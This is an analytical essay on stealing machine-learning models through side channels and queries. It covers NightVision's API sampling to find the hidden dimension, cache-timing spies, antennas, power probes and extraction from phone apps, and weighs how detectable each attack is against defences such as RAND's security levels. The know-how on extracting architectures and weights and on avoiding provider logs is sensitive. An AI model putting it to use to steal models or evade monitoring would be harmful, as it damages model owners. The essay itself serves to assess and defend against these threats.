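Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and d is 4,096. For each prompt, the model computes 128,000 scores from 4,096 numbers. An attacker who puts the scores for many prompts into a table, one row per prompt, will find at most 4,096 independent rows, and every other row is a weighted sum of those. Counting the independent rows gives d.

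Earlier attacks filled this table using a setting that let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Providers have since restricted it, and NightVision assumes an API that gives only the probability of the token the model picked. The attacker sends the same prompts repeatedly until more than d tokens have each appeared at least once under every prompt. The prompts are odd strings of characters, including emoji and Braille, because the model's predictions are less certain after them and it picks from a wider range of tokens.

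A simple model shows why this takes so many samples. If all V tokens were equally likely and the attacker drew N samples for each of D prompts, the common set would contain about

V · (1 − e^(−N/V))^D

tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and 4,096 prompts, 910,000 samples per prompt would give about 4,500 common tokens, which is just enough for a hidden dimension of 4,096. That comes to 3.7 billion samples in total. Real models favour some tokens heavily, and Ellis and colleagues found that the attack needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of weights.

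In tests on 32 open models with known dimensions, NightVision's estimate of the hidden dimension was off by 23 percent on average. It was exact for four models and within 10 percent for twelve. For mixture-of-experts models, the average error was 9 percent.

The attacker estimates the number of layers from timing. A model must process the whole prompt before producing its first token, and the time this takes grows with the number of layers, the length of the prompt and the hidden dimension. For models with at least three billion weights, estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53 percent on average when the hidden dimension was accurate. With an error of that size, the estimate for an 80-layer model would be about 38 or 122 layers.

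This attack would be very visible in a provider's logs. Even at 100 tokens per request, 200 billion tokens would take two billion requests, about 13 times as many as Anthropic counted from Alibaba in three months, and most of them would contain gibberish. The attack would also cost $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. The timing part needs only 10 million tokens, but it works only if the attacker knows the hidden dimension. Ellis and colleagues also cite a 2026 method by Li that estimates a model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. A few thousand such questions would be much harder to notice.

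ModelSpy revealed more about an architecture than NightVision did, using an antenna recording of about a tenth of a second. But the antenna was metres from a single consumer graphics card, while NightVision works from any distance. An attacker who wants an architecture may therefore have to either leave billions of log entries or go to the building where the model runs.

### What observers leave behind

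An antenna leaves no record in the service it monitors, but someone has to bring it within range. Xiao and colleagues' backpack would hide the equipment from a passer-by, but security cameras, badge readers and visitor lists may still record the person carrying it. Nobody will check those records without a reason, though. A receiver left in place for weeks would make repeated visits unnecessary, but a cleaner or technician could find it, and it might have fingerprints or a serial number on it.

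A probe beside the chip is more conspicuous. In the attacks on the Jetson boards, the attacker removed the heat sink and recorded for one to ten days. In a staffed server room, the equipment would have to go unnoticed all that time. But a thief who bought the device can do the work at home, where the company that sold it can't see him.

An attacker who uses a spy program leaves much the same record as one who sends queries. The attacker needs an account with the cloud provider, pays for it and connects from a network address. The provider also knows which customers shared a machine and when. But the model's owner usually has none of this information, and the provider has little reason to investigate a rented server that does calculations all day.

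The program's behaviour may be more suspicious. Processors count events such as cache misses, when data isn't in the cache, to help engineers diagnose slow software. A detector can read these counters many times a second and look for patterns that resemble a known attack or differ from normal activity. A spy that checks the cache every 2,000 clock cycles does so 1.5 million times a second on a 3-gigahertz processor. This would stand out on a quiet web server, but less so on a machine that runs databases or other neural networks, which also cause many cache misses because they read more data than the cache can hold.

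The spy can check less often to attract less attention, but this makes its trace coarser. It can also finish quickly. Hong and colleagues reconstructed two networks after watching one run of each, so a detector that needs several seconds of readings might raise the alarm after the spy has the data it needs.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a cloud provider watches 100,000 programs, one of which is a spy, and its detector catches 99 percent of spies but flags 1 percent of honest programs every day. The provider would get about 1,000 false alarms a day and probably one real one. To get only ten false alarms a day, it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. In a laboratory test with 100 spies and 100 honest programs, the same detector would produce 99 correct alarms and one false one. Accuracy in such a test is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would work in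 a cloud, unless the researchers also measured false alarms on a realistic mix of programs.

The model's owner might notice slower responses, but a harmless program sharing the machine can cause the same delay. An operating system that interrupts an enclave after every instruction slows it down far more, but in that case the attacker runs the machine and keeps most of its logs.

Anyone who opens the computer may find a recorder attached to a bus or memory slot. An attacker normally has to switch the machine off to insert the recorder and again to remove it, so the owner may notice an unexplained restart each time. After the recorder is removed, those restarts may be the only evidence left. In *TEE.fail*, the attacker also modified the operating system, and a later inspection could reveal the changes if he left them in place.

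| Attack | What the model's owner could see | Who would have to look | What survives afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the service | Accounts, payments, times and prompts | The owner, and any cloud platforms or resellers in between | The logs, for as long as someone keeps them |
| Logs bought from a reseller | Only ordinary customers' requests | The reseller, or someone inside the buyer's company | Copies of the logs and a record of the sale |
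| Antenna some metres away | Nothing in the service's logs | Guards and staff in the building | Camera footage and visitor lists, until someone deletes them |
| Probe beside the chip | Nothing, unless the owner can inspect the device | Whoever has the device | Signs of opening, if the owner gets the device back |
| Spy program on the same machine | Perhaps slower answers | The cloud provider | The spy's account and payments, and counter readings if someone stored them |
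| Recorder on a bus or memory slot | A restart, and altered hardware if the owner can inspect the machine | Technicians at the site | Records of the restarts, and the recorder if the thief leaves it |
| Radio receiver near a mobile network | Nothing | The mobile operator | A failed attempt to connect, if the operator recorded it |

The last row refers to FLINT and its unregistered SIM card.

### Are passive attacks stealthier?

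Papers on side-channel attacks often call them stealthy because they need no queries. This does keep them out of the service's query log, but a guard might still stop someone carrying a receiver in a backpack, and a cloud provider might still investigate a spy program. Researchers could measure how likely this is by hiding receivers in buildings whose staff don't know about the test, or by running spy programs on a real cloud with the provider's permission, and counting how many attract attention.

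Barbaza and colleagues partly measured how visible their hardware Trojan is. It caused no extra reception errors as long as it changed the Wi-Fi signal only slightly, so an ordinary user would see nothing wrong. An engineer who examined the signal with suitable instruments might still find the changes.

The comparison also depends on what the thief wants. If someone who has recorded the architecture then queries the service to train a surrogate, those queries will appear in the provider's logs. The inputs of a physical attack will also appear there if they have to be sent through an API. Horvath and colleagues repeated each input 500 times in their experiment on the RTX 4090, and a provider could find such traffic just by counting identical inputs.

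Side channels can make an active attack harder to notice. With the proportional reduction that Zhang and colleagues achieved using energy readings, an attack that once took a million queries would take 8,000, which a provider could easily overlook. But the attacker has to run a program on the victim's machine, where someone else might notice it.

Detection also has different consequences for the two kinds of attack. Banning an account that sends suspicious queries stops only some of the traffic, and the thief can open another account. A technician who finds an antenna or a recorder has physical evidence and may also catch the thief. An attacker who fears arrest more than a ban might therefore prefer queries, even if they are more likely to be noticed.

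### Why few known cases prove little

Few, if any, model thefts through side channels are publicly known, while Anthropic alone has described query-based campaigns by several companies. This difference doesn't establish that passive theft is rare, as an invented example shows.

Suppose thieves copy 100 models by querying them and another 100 passively, through side channels. If victims discover 90 of the query-based thefts and one of the passive thefts, a count of known cases would make query-based theft look 90 times as common, although both happened equally often.

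Victims also don't publish everything they discover, which further reduces the number of known cases. Anthropic had a reason to publish its findings, because they supported a policy argument it was making. A company that found a recorder inside one of its servers might keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers. If victims published only half of the passive thefts they discovered, the expected number of known cases would fall to 0.05.

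The 90 percent figure may be too high even for query attacks. The campaigns in Anthropic's reports involved hundreds of thousands to many millions of exchanges. A thief who copied the X-ray classifier with 20,000 images, sent from a few accounts over several months, might not appear in such a report.

The lack of known cases is no evidence of hidden thefts either, because there would also be no known cases if nobody had ever stolen a model this way. In the example, the chance that all ten passive thefts stay undiscovered is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, while the chance of hearing of no thefts if none happened is 100 percent. Someone who at first considered these two possibilities equally likely should, after hearing of no cases, lower the probability of ten hidden thefts only from 50 to about 47.5 percent. At a discovery rate of 1 percent, the chance of hearing of no cases would fall to 5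 percent only after about 300 thefts.

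## Where passive observation is realistic

In most of the side-channel attacks, the researchers owned the victim's hardware and could put a probe or a spy program wherever they liked. A real thief is limited to the access he can get. He could also query the model, copy its file or pay someone who has access to it, so he will use a side channel only if those methods are harder.

### A device the attacker owns

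Suppose the X-ray company puts its model into a phone app for rural doctors. A rival who installs the app has the best access of any attacker, because he can open the phone, leave a probe on the chip for weeks and run any image he likes through the model.

An attacker who has the phone is in the best position to use a side channel, but he gains almost nothing by staying passive because he can run any image. If the phone is offline, nobody counts his queries, and he can train a surrogate on as many answers as he has time to collect. If he prefers to measure the phone with a probe, choosing the inputs can shorten the search for each weight, as in BarraCUDA. A passive attacker gives up control over the inputs to stay out of the provider's logs, but an offline phone sends no logs, so avoiding queries matters least here.

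Often the rival doesn't need a side channel either. One study reviewed in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) covered three app stores and found that between 34 and 76 percent of models, depending on the store, had no protection. Anyone could unpack those apps and copy the model file. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that Sun and others found that, overall, 41 percent of machine-learning apps left their models unprotected, and that they could still extract models from 66 percent of the rest. Models could therefore be taken from about 80 percent of the apps (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66).

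Encrypting the file often fails to protect the model because the app has to decrypt it before using it. Nayan and colleagues describe a tool that finds the decrypted copy in the phone's memory. The tool worked even on models with three layers of encryption. The thief may still not know what form of input the model expects. DeMistify, an attack described in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), solves this problem automatically by working out how the app itself calls the model. It could reuse the models of 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

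Some of these app surveys are more than five years old, and companies may protect their models better now. A phone can also run a model in a protected area of the processor that its owner can't read. According to Nayan and colleagues, these areas are usually slow and have too little memory for large models. A probe might be the rival's best option against a small model that does fit, but he would still want to feed the model his own inputs.

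The owner of a device doesn't always know its exact inputs. If a sealed camera encrypts the link between its image sensor and its processor, the owner can choose the scene but doesn't learn the pixel values. He can still try to recover the model's architecture, but he is hardly better placed to recover its weights than a passive attacker.

Avoiding queries matters more to attackers who can't send them or are afraid to. An unreleased model has no public service to query. A company banned by a provider may struggle to keep an account open, and a thief with a reputation to lose may not want a log linking him to thousands of X-ray queries.

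### A device in a public place

A traffic camera or a talking information kiosk may run its model on a chip within reach of the street. The attacker could be a passer-by with an antenna or a technician with a key to the cabinet. Alhalawani and colleagues argue that such devices often stand in accessible places and have weaker physical protection than servers.

Recordings of a small language model running on a Raspberry Pi 5 show what a nearby observer could learn about its architecture. The trace has one long section while the model processes the prompt, then a shorter one for each further token it generates. Within each token's section, the model's 16 repeated blocks appear one after another, so an observer can count them without knowing what the conversation says.

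A passer-by attacking a kiosk would face harder conditions than in this laboratory test on a bare circuit board. They would have to open the kiosk's case unless a weaker signal from outside was enough. They would also know only roughly what a camera saw or what a visitor typed, which isn't enough for the known-input attacks on weights.

In most cases a thief could buy the same product. Every unit of a mass-produced camera normally contains the same weights, so he can work on his own unit at home with inputs of his choice. Watching the public device makes sense if the product isn't for sale, or if the operator has trained that particular unit further. A police force might have such a camera, for example. Even then, stealing the device might be easier than recording it for weeks.

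### An office workstation behind a wall

ModelSpy was designed for an attacker in this position, perhaps a visitor or a tenant next door. Because this attacker doesn't have the model's inputs, he can expect to recover its architecture at most.

An attacker who can enter the room has better options than passive observation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, mentions a 180-dollar USB cable that can give an outsider full control of a computer. He could then copy the model, including its weights. However, someone has to plug the cable in, and it may trigger a security alarm, whereas an attacker observing from the corridor never touches the machine.

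A malicious program on the workstation could probably copy the model as well as watch it run. In *Shape and Substance*, the attacker's program runs under the same user account as the victim's model. It can't read the model's memory, so it infers the shape of a private image from how long the model takes to process it, which is about 2.3 times as long for a square image as for a rectangular one. This makes sense for an attacker who wants the image, but one who wants the model could usually copy it from the disk, because programs under one account can normally open the same files.

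People can also pass on the architecture by word of mouth. RAND points out that it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and that many employees need to know it, so a rival could learn it by hiring one of them. ModelSpy would be most useful to someone who has no contact inside the company and wants to know about a prototype that nobody outside can query.

### A shared cloud machine

Here the attacker is another customer of the cloud provider, and his program shares some hardware with the victim's. He doesn't know the inputs to the victim's model. The cache attacks could give him an architecture, and GPU readings could help him recognise a known model.

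He first has to get onto the same machine. Suppose a provider has 10,000 suitable servers and places customers at random, the X-ray company uses 20 of them, and the thief rents space on 100. The chance that he shares at least one with the company is

1 − (1 − 20/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

An attacker can rent more servers or keep trying, but he also has to recognise the right machine when he lands on it. If the target company rents whole servers, as it might for a large model, he has no chance of sharing one with it.

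Stolen access would give an attacker more than passive observation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, asked experts how attackers might obtain an AI company's technical know-how, including its model architectures. The experts thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems. On a cloud server, the same mistakes could expose the model's file. If the model has a public API, the attacker can query it without stealing access.

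### A dedicated server and its power supply

If the company rents a whole server, the likely attacker works for the provider or has bribed someone who does. He can reach the power cables, the memory slots and the link to the GPU. He can copy the weights directly if the disk and the link are unencrypted, but if the company has encrypted both, he may have to measure the server's power draw instead.

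An attacker measuring a server's power use at the provider's site would not look out of place, because providers measure power anyway. He wouldn't know the inputs, which reach the server encrypted, unless he queried the service himself, which would make the attack active.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured how much such a power signal reveals. They want to help inspectors enforce AI agreements under which a company would declare what its GPUs are doing. They recorded 930 five-second traces from the power supply of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not seen before.

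Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a coil around the power cable of the same type of GPU. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU ran a small language model with 168 million weights. His detector learned only from examples of permitted work (generating tokens, reading prompts and idling). It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, even when he tried to disguise it. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

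This is good independent evidence that an outside observer can tell what kind of work a GPU is doing without seeing inputs or sending queries. But a thief also wants to know things like the model's architecture, and neither test measured whether the classifier could tell one architecture from another. Its success on unseen models shows that training looks similar across models, which is little evidence of how well an observer could tell those models apart.

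Kimpson also measured how stable the signal is. With a reference recorded over several days, the detector flagged only 0.6 percent of the token generation on the test day. In an exploratory check, he used about four minutes of one run as the reference, and the detector flagged 11 percent of the rest of that run and 29 percent of the same work on other days. The GPU, the model and the coil were unchanged.

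A thief who profiles for a single afternoon could therefore misread a recording made the following week. Profiling over several days reduces the problem, but he can normally do this only on his own card, whereas Kimpson profiled the same card he later monitored. The choice of examples also matters. Kimpson trained another classifier on separate recordings from the same GPU, following Gargiulo and Kulp's design. It caught only 0.6 percent of the windows in one run where training and inference shared the GPU, and it labelled every window of prompt reading as training.

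### What scale does to the signal

Most of the experiments used one processor and one program. A large service changes the signal in several ways, some of which help the observer.

Splitting a model across several GPUs limits what a probe on one of them can reveal. Suppose a language model has 80 layers and runs on eight GPUs. If each GPU holds ten layers, the probe may reveal the repeated block but not how many times it repeats. If each GPU instead holds an eighth of every layer, the probe sees all 80 layers, but each looks an eighth of its true width, so the attacker has to know the number of GPUs to work out the real width. In either case, recovering all the weights would require measurements from all eight GPUs.

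Someone who measures the power supply of a row of servers sees the sum of their signals. If each GPU causes a swing of one unit, K GPUs working in step cause a swing of K, while N GPUs doing unrelated work cause a combined swing of only about √N. A single GPU among 64 unrelated ones would therefore give a signal of 1 against noise of about 8. Eight GPUs in step would raise the signal to 8, and an observer could improve that signal-to-noise ratio by averaging.

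Large power swings occur in practice. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes training runs in which thousands of GPUs pause and resume together, sharply enough to strain transformers and generators. Oracle's software is meant to smooth these swings to protect the power supply, but it would presumably also hide some of the rhythm from an observer. *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops* (Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues, 2026) attributes large power oscillations on cloud GPUs to the regular structure of language-model inference. Xiao and colleagues left models running on several GPUs to future work, and Kimpson didn't test one coil on several GPUs.

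**Batches.** A server usually processes many users' requests together, so each weight is multiplied by many inputs at once. If 64 requests share a pass and the attacker knows only one of them, the other 63 act as noise. The attacker then needs up to 64 times as many traces, or 6.4 million instead of 100,000. The increase is smaller if most of the noise comes from sources other than those requests.

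Large batches can help an observer recover the architecture. They strengthened ModelSpy's signal, but the images in each batch were all the same size and went through the layers together. A language-model service may read a long prompt for one user while it generates single tokens for others. Kimpson notes that arithmetic speed limits prompt reading while memory speed limits token generation, so the same layers produce different signals. When he left prompt reading out of his detector's reference, the detector flagged all prompt reading as unfamiliar. He recorded the two kinds of work separately, but a real service would often mix them.

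GPU software often fuses several steps, such as a convolution and the ReLU that follows it, into one program. This removes the pause that Maia and colleagues used to find the boundary between steps. An attacker who profiles the same software the victim uses can learn what the fused steps look like, but will make more mistakes after profiling different software. ModelSpy's error rate rose when the victim switched libraries, although libraries also differ in other ways.

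A processor lowers its clock speed when it gets hot or reaches its power limit. If the clock drops from 1.8 to 1.5 GHz, a layer limited by arithmetic takes 20 percent longer, while one limited by memory takes about the same time as before. By Liang and colleagues' measurements, that slowdown would make a convolution with 64 kernels look like one with nearly 80. An attacker who expects round numbers would still guess 64, but he would have more trouble with an unusual design. Alhalawani and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the clock speed. When Kimpson lowered the GPU's power limit to disguise training, his detector still noticed. This shows that the signal still differed from that of permitted work, but not that anyone could still read the layers from it.

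**Neighbouring programs.** Kimpson also ran training and inference as two programs taking turns on one GPU. His detector distinguished the mixture from inference alone in every window. A thief would also have to separate the victim's layers from the other program's, which the study didn't attempt. Fu and colleagues' power readings across GPU partitions show that some information about one customer's work can still be recovered when the GPU is shared, at least on a machine where the researchers controlled what ran.

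### A guarded data centre

The most valuable language models run in fenced, guarded data centres with thousands of similar machines, so an outsider can't get within a few metres of a particular GPU. They might be able to measure the whole site's power use, or recruit someone who works there.

Site-wide measurements could still reveal something about a training run. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate of the arithmetic in one training step is 6 · N · B, where N is the number of weights and B the number of tokens in the step. An observer who can estimate the site's computing speed R, and who reads the length of a step T from the rhythm of its power use, gets

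N · B = R · T / 6

Suppose R is 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second and a step takes ten seconds. The model has about 167 billion weights if each step contains 4 million tokens, but about 42 billion if each step contains 16 million. The observer learns roughly how much computation the company is doing but little about the design of its model.

RAND's 2024 report considers what kind of attacker could do better. It is based partly on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including side channels, physical break-ins and bribery. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and regarded insiders as a serious threat, but they disagreed widely about side channels.

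RAND sorts attackers into five levels. The lowest is an amateur with $1,000. The third includes disgruntled employees, as well as criminal groups with up to $1 million. The fourth is a typical operation by a leading intelligence agency, in which about 100 specialists have a year and up to $10 million. The fifth is an operation that the most capable states reserve for their top priorities, with 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion.

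In the 2026 follow-up, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend radio shielding and monitoring for radio side channels only from the fourth level upwards. RAND generally assigns a defence to the level of the weakest attacker who could plausibly carry out the attack, so they seem to see radio side channels mainly as a tool of intelligence agencies. That seems reasonable for a guarded site, but it may be too reassuring for an office with a single graphics card, because ModelSpy's equipment fits in a backpack. The workshop behind the follow-up took place in May 2025, before Xiao and colleagues presented ModelSpy.

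The same experts rated recruiting or deceiving people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, and they worried about it more than anything else. An agency that can place a probe inside a guarded data centre probably already has someone working there, who may be able to reach the weights more directly.

If such an agency did use a side channel, it might look for a key instead of the weights. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in a summary of RAND's categories, describes side channels as a way to steal the key that gives access to the weights. A key is much smaller than the model, typically 256 bits compared with 8 trillion for a one-terabyte model. The thief would still need to get the encrypted file out, and RAND considers such large transfers comparatively easy to monitor.

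RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility meant to withstand even the fifth level. It separates the system into strictly isolated parts, uses links that physically allow data to flow only one way, and severely restricts who may touch the machines. Its software is hard to change and its connections to the outside are limited, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. An ordinary commercial service would be hard to run within those limits.

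| Setting | Likely attacker | What he knows about the inputs | What a side channel could give him | Easier route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A device he owns | A customer or rival | Usually everything, because he supplies them | Architecture, and perhaps weights | Copying the file, or querying without limit |
| A device in a public place | A passer-by or technician | Roughly what the device sees or hears | Architecture, if he gets close enough | Buying the same product |
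| An office workstation | A visitor or neighbour | Nothing | Architecture | An employee, or a malicious program |
| A shared cloud machine | Another customer | Nothing | Architecture, or the name of a known model | Queries, or exposed passwords |
| A dedicated server | The provider's staff | Nothing, if they arrive encrypted | The kind of work, and perhaps some of the architecture | Copying from the disk or the link, if unencrypted |
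| A guarded data centre | An intelligence agency | Nothing | From outside, the kind and amount of work | Insiders, or queries |

### Does edge AI favour the passive thief?

Hardware researchers have good reasons to expect more physical attacks. Companies are moving models from data centres into phones, cameras and medical devices, partly to keep users' data private, and a stranger could get hold of any of these devices. The attacks have also advanced from microcontrollers in 2018 to the Tensor Cores of a small GPU in 2026. Copying a model's files is easier, but companies may prevent it by encrypting the files and running the model in protected memory. A thief could still take physical measurements of the chip.

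The lack of public cases doesn't refute this. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they know about never became public.

People who doubt that passive attacks are realistic can point to current practice. Sun and others extracted models from most of the phone apps they studied using much simpler methods. Nayan and colleagues found that most defences against copying models out of apps came from industry, but they knew of no industry defence against side channels. They also note that a spy program has to get onto the victim's device and then store or send out its recordings, which gives the owner more chances to notice it.

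Their attempt to reproduce published attacks also supports the sceptics. They list 14 attacks that use side channels or intercepted data. Only three had public code, and they could reproduce two. They reproduced three of the four attacks on app files in the same list.

The sceptics' arguments have limits. Companies may lack defences against side channels because these would require new hardware, not because they judged the danger to be small. An attacker with an antenna in a corridor also doesn't need access to the victim's device. But for stealing weights, the sceptics have the better case in all six settings today, because each setting either offers an easier route or lacks the inputs that the published attacks need. For stealing the architecture, passive observation is most plausible against an unreleased model on a single machine in an ordinary office, or on a rented server whose owner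 has encrypted everything but left its power use exposed.

The spread of edge AI gives many more people a device they can probe, but most of them will own that device and can run it on any inputs they choose. It therefore helps physical attackers in general far more than it helps those who cannot query the model.
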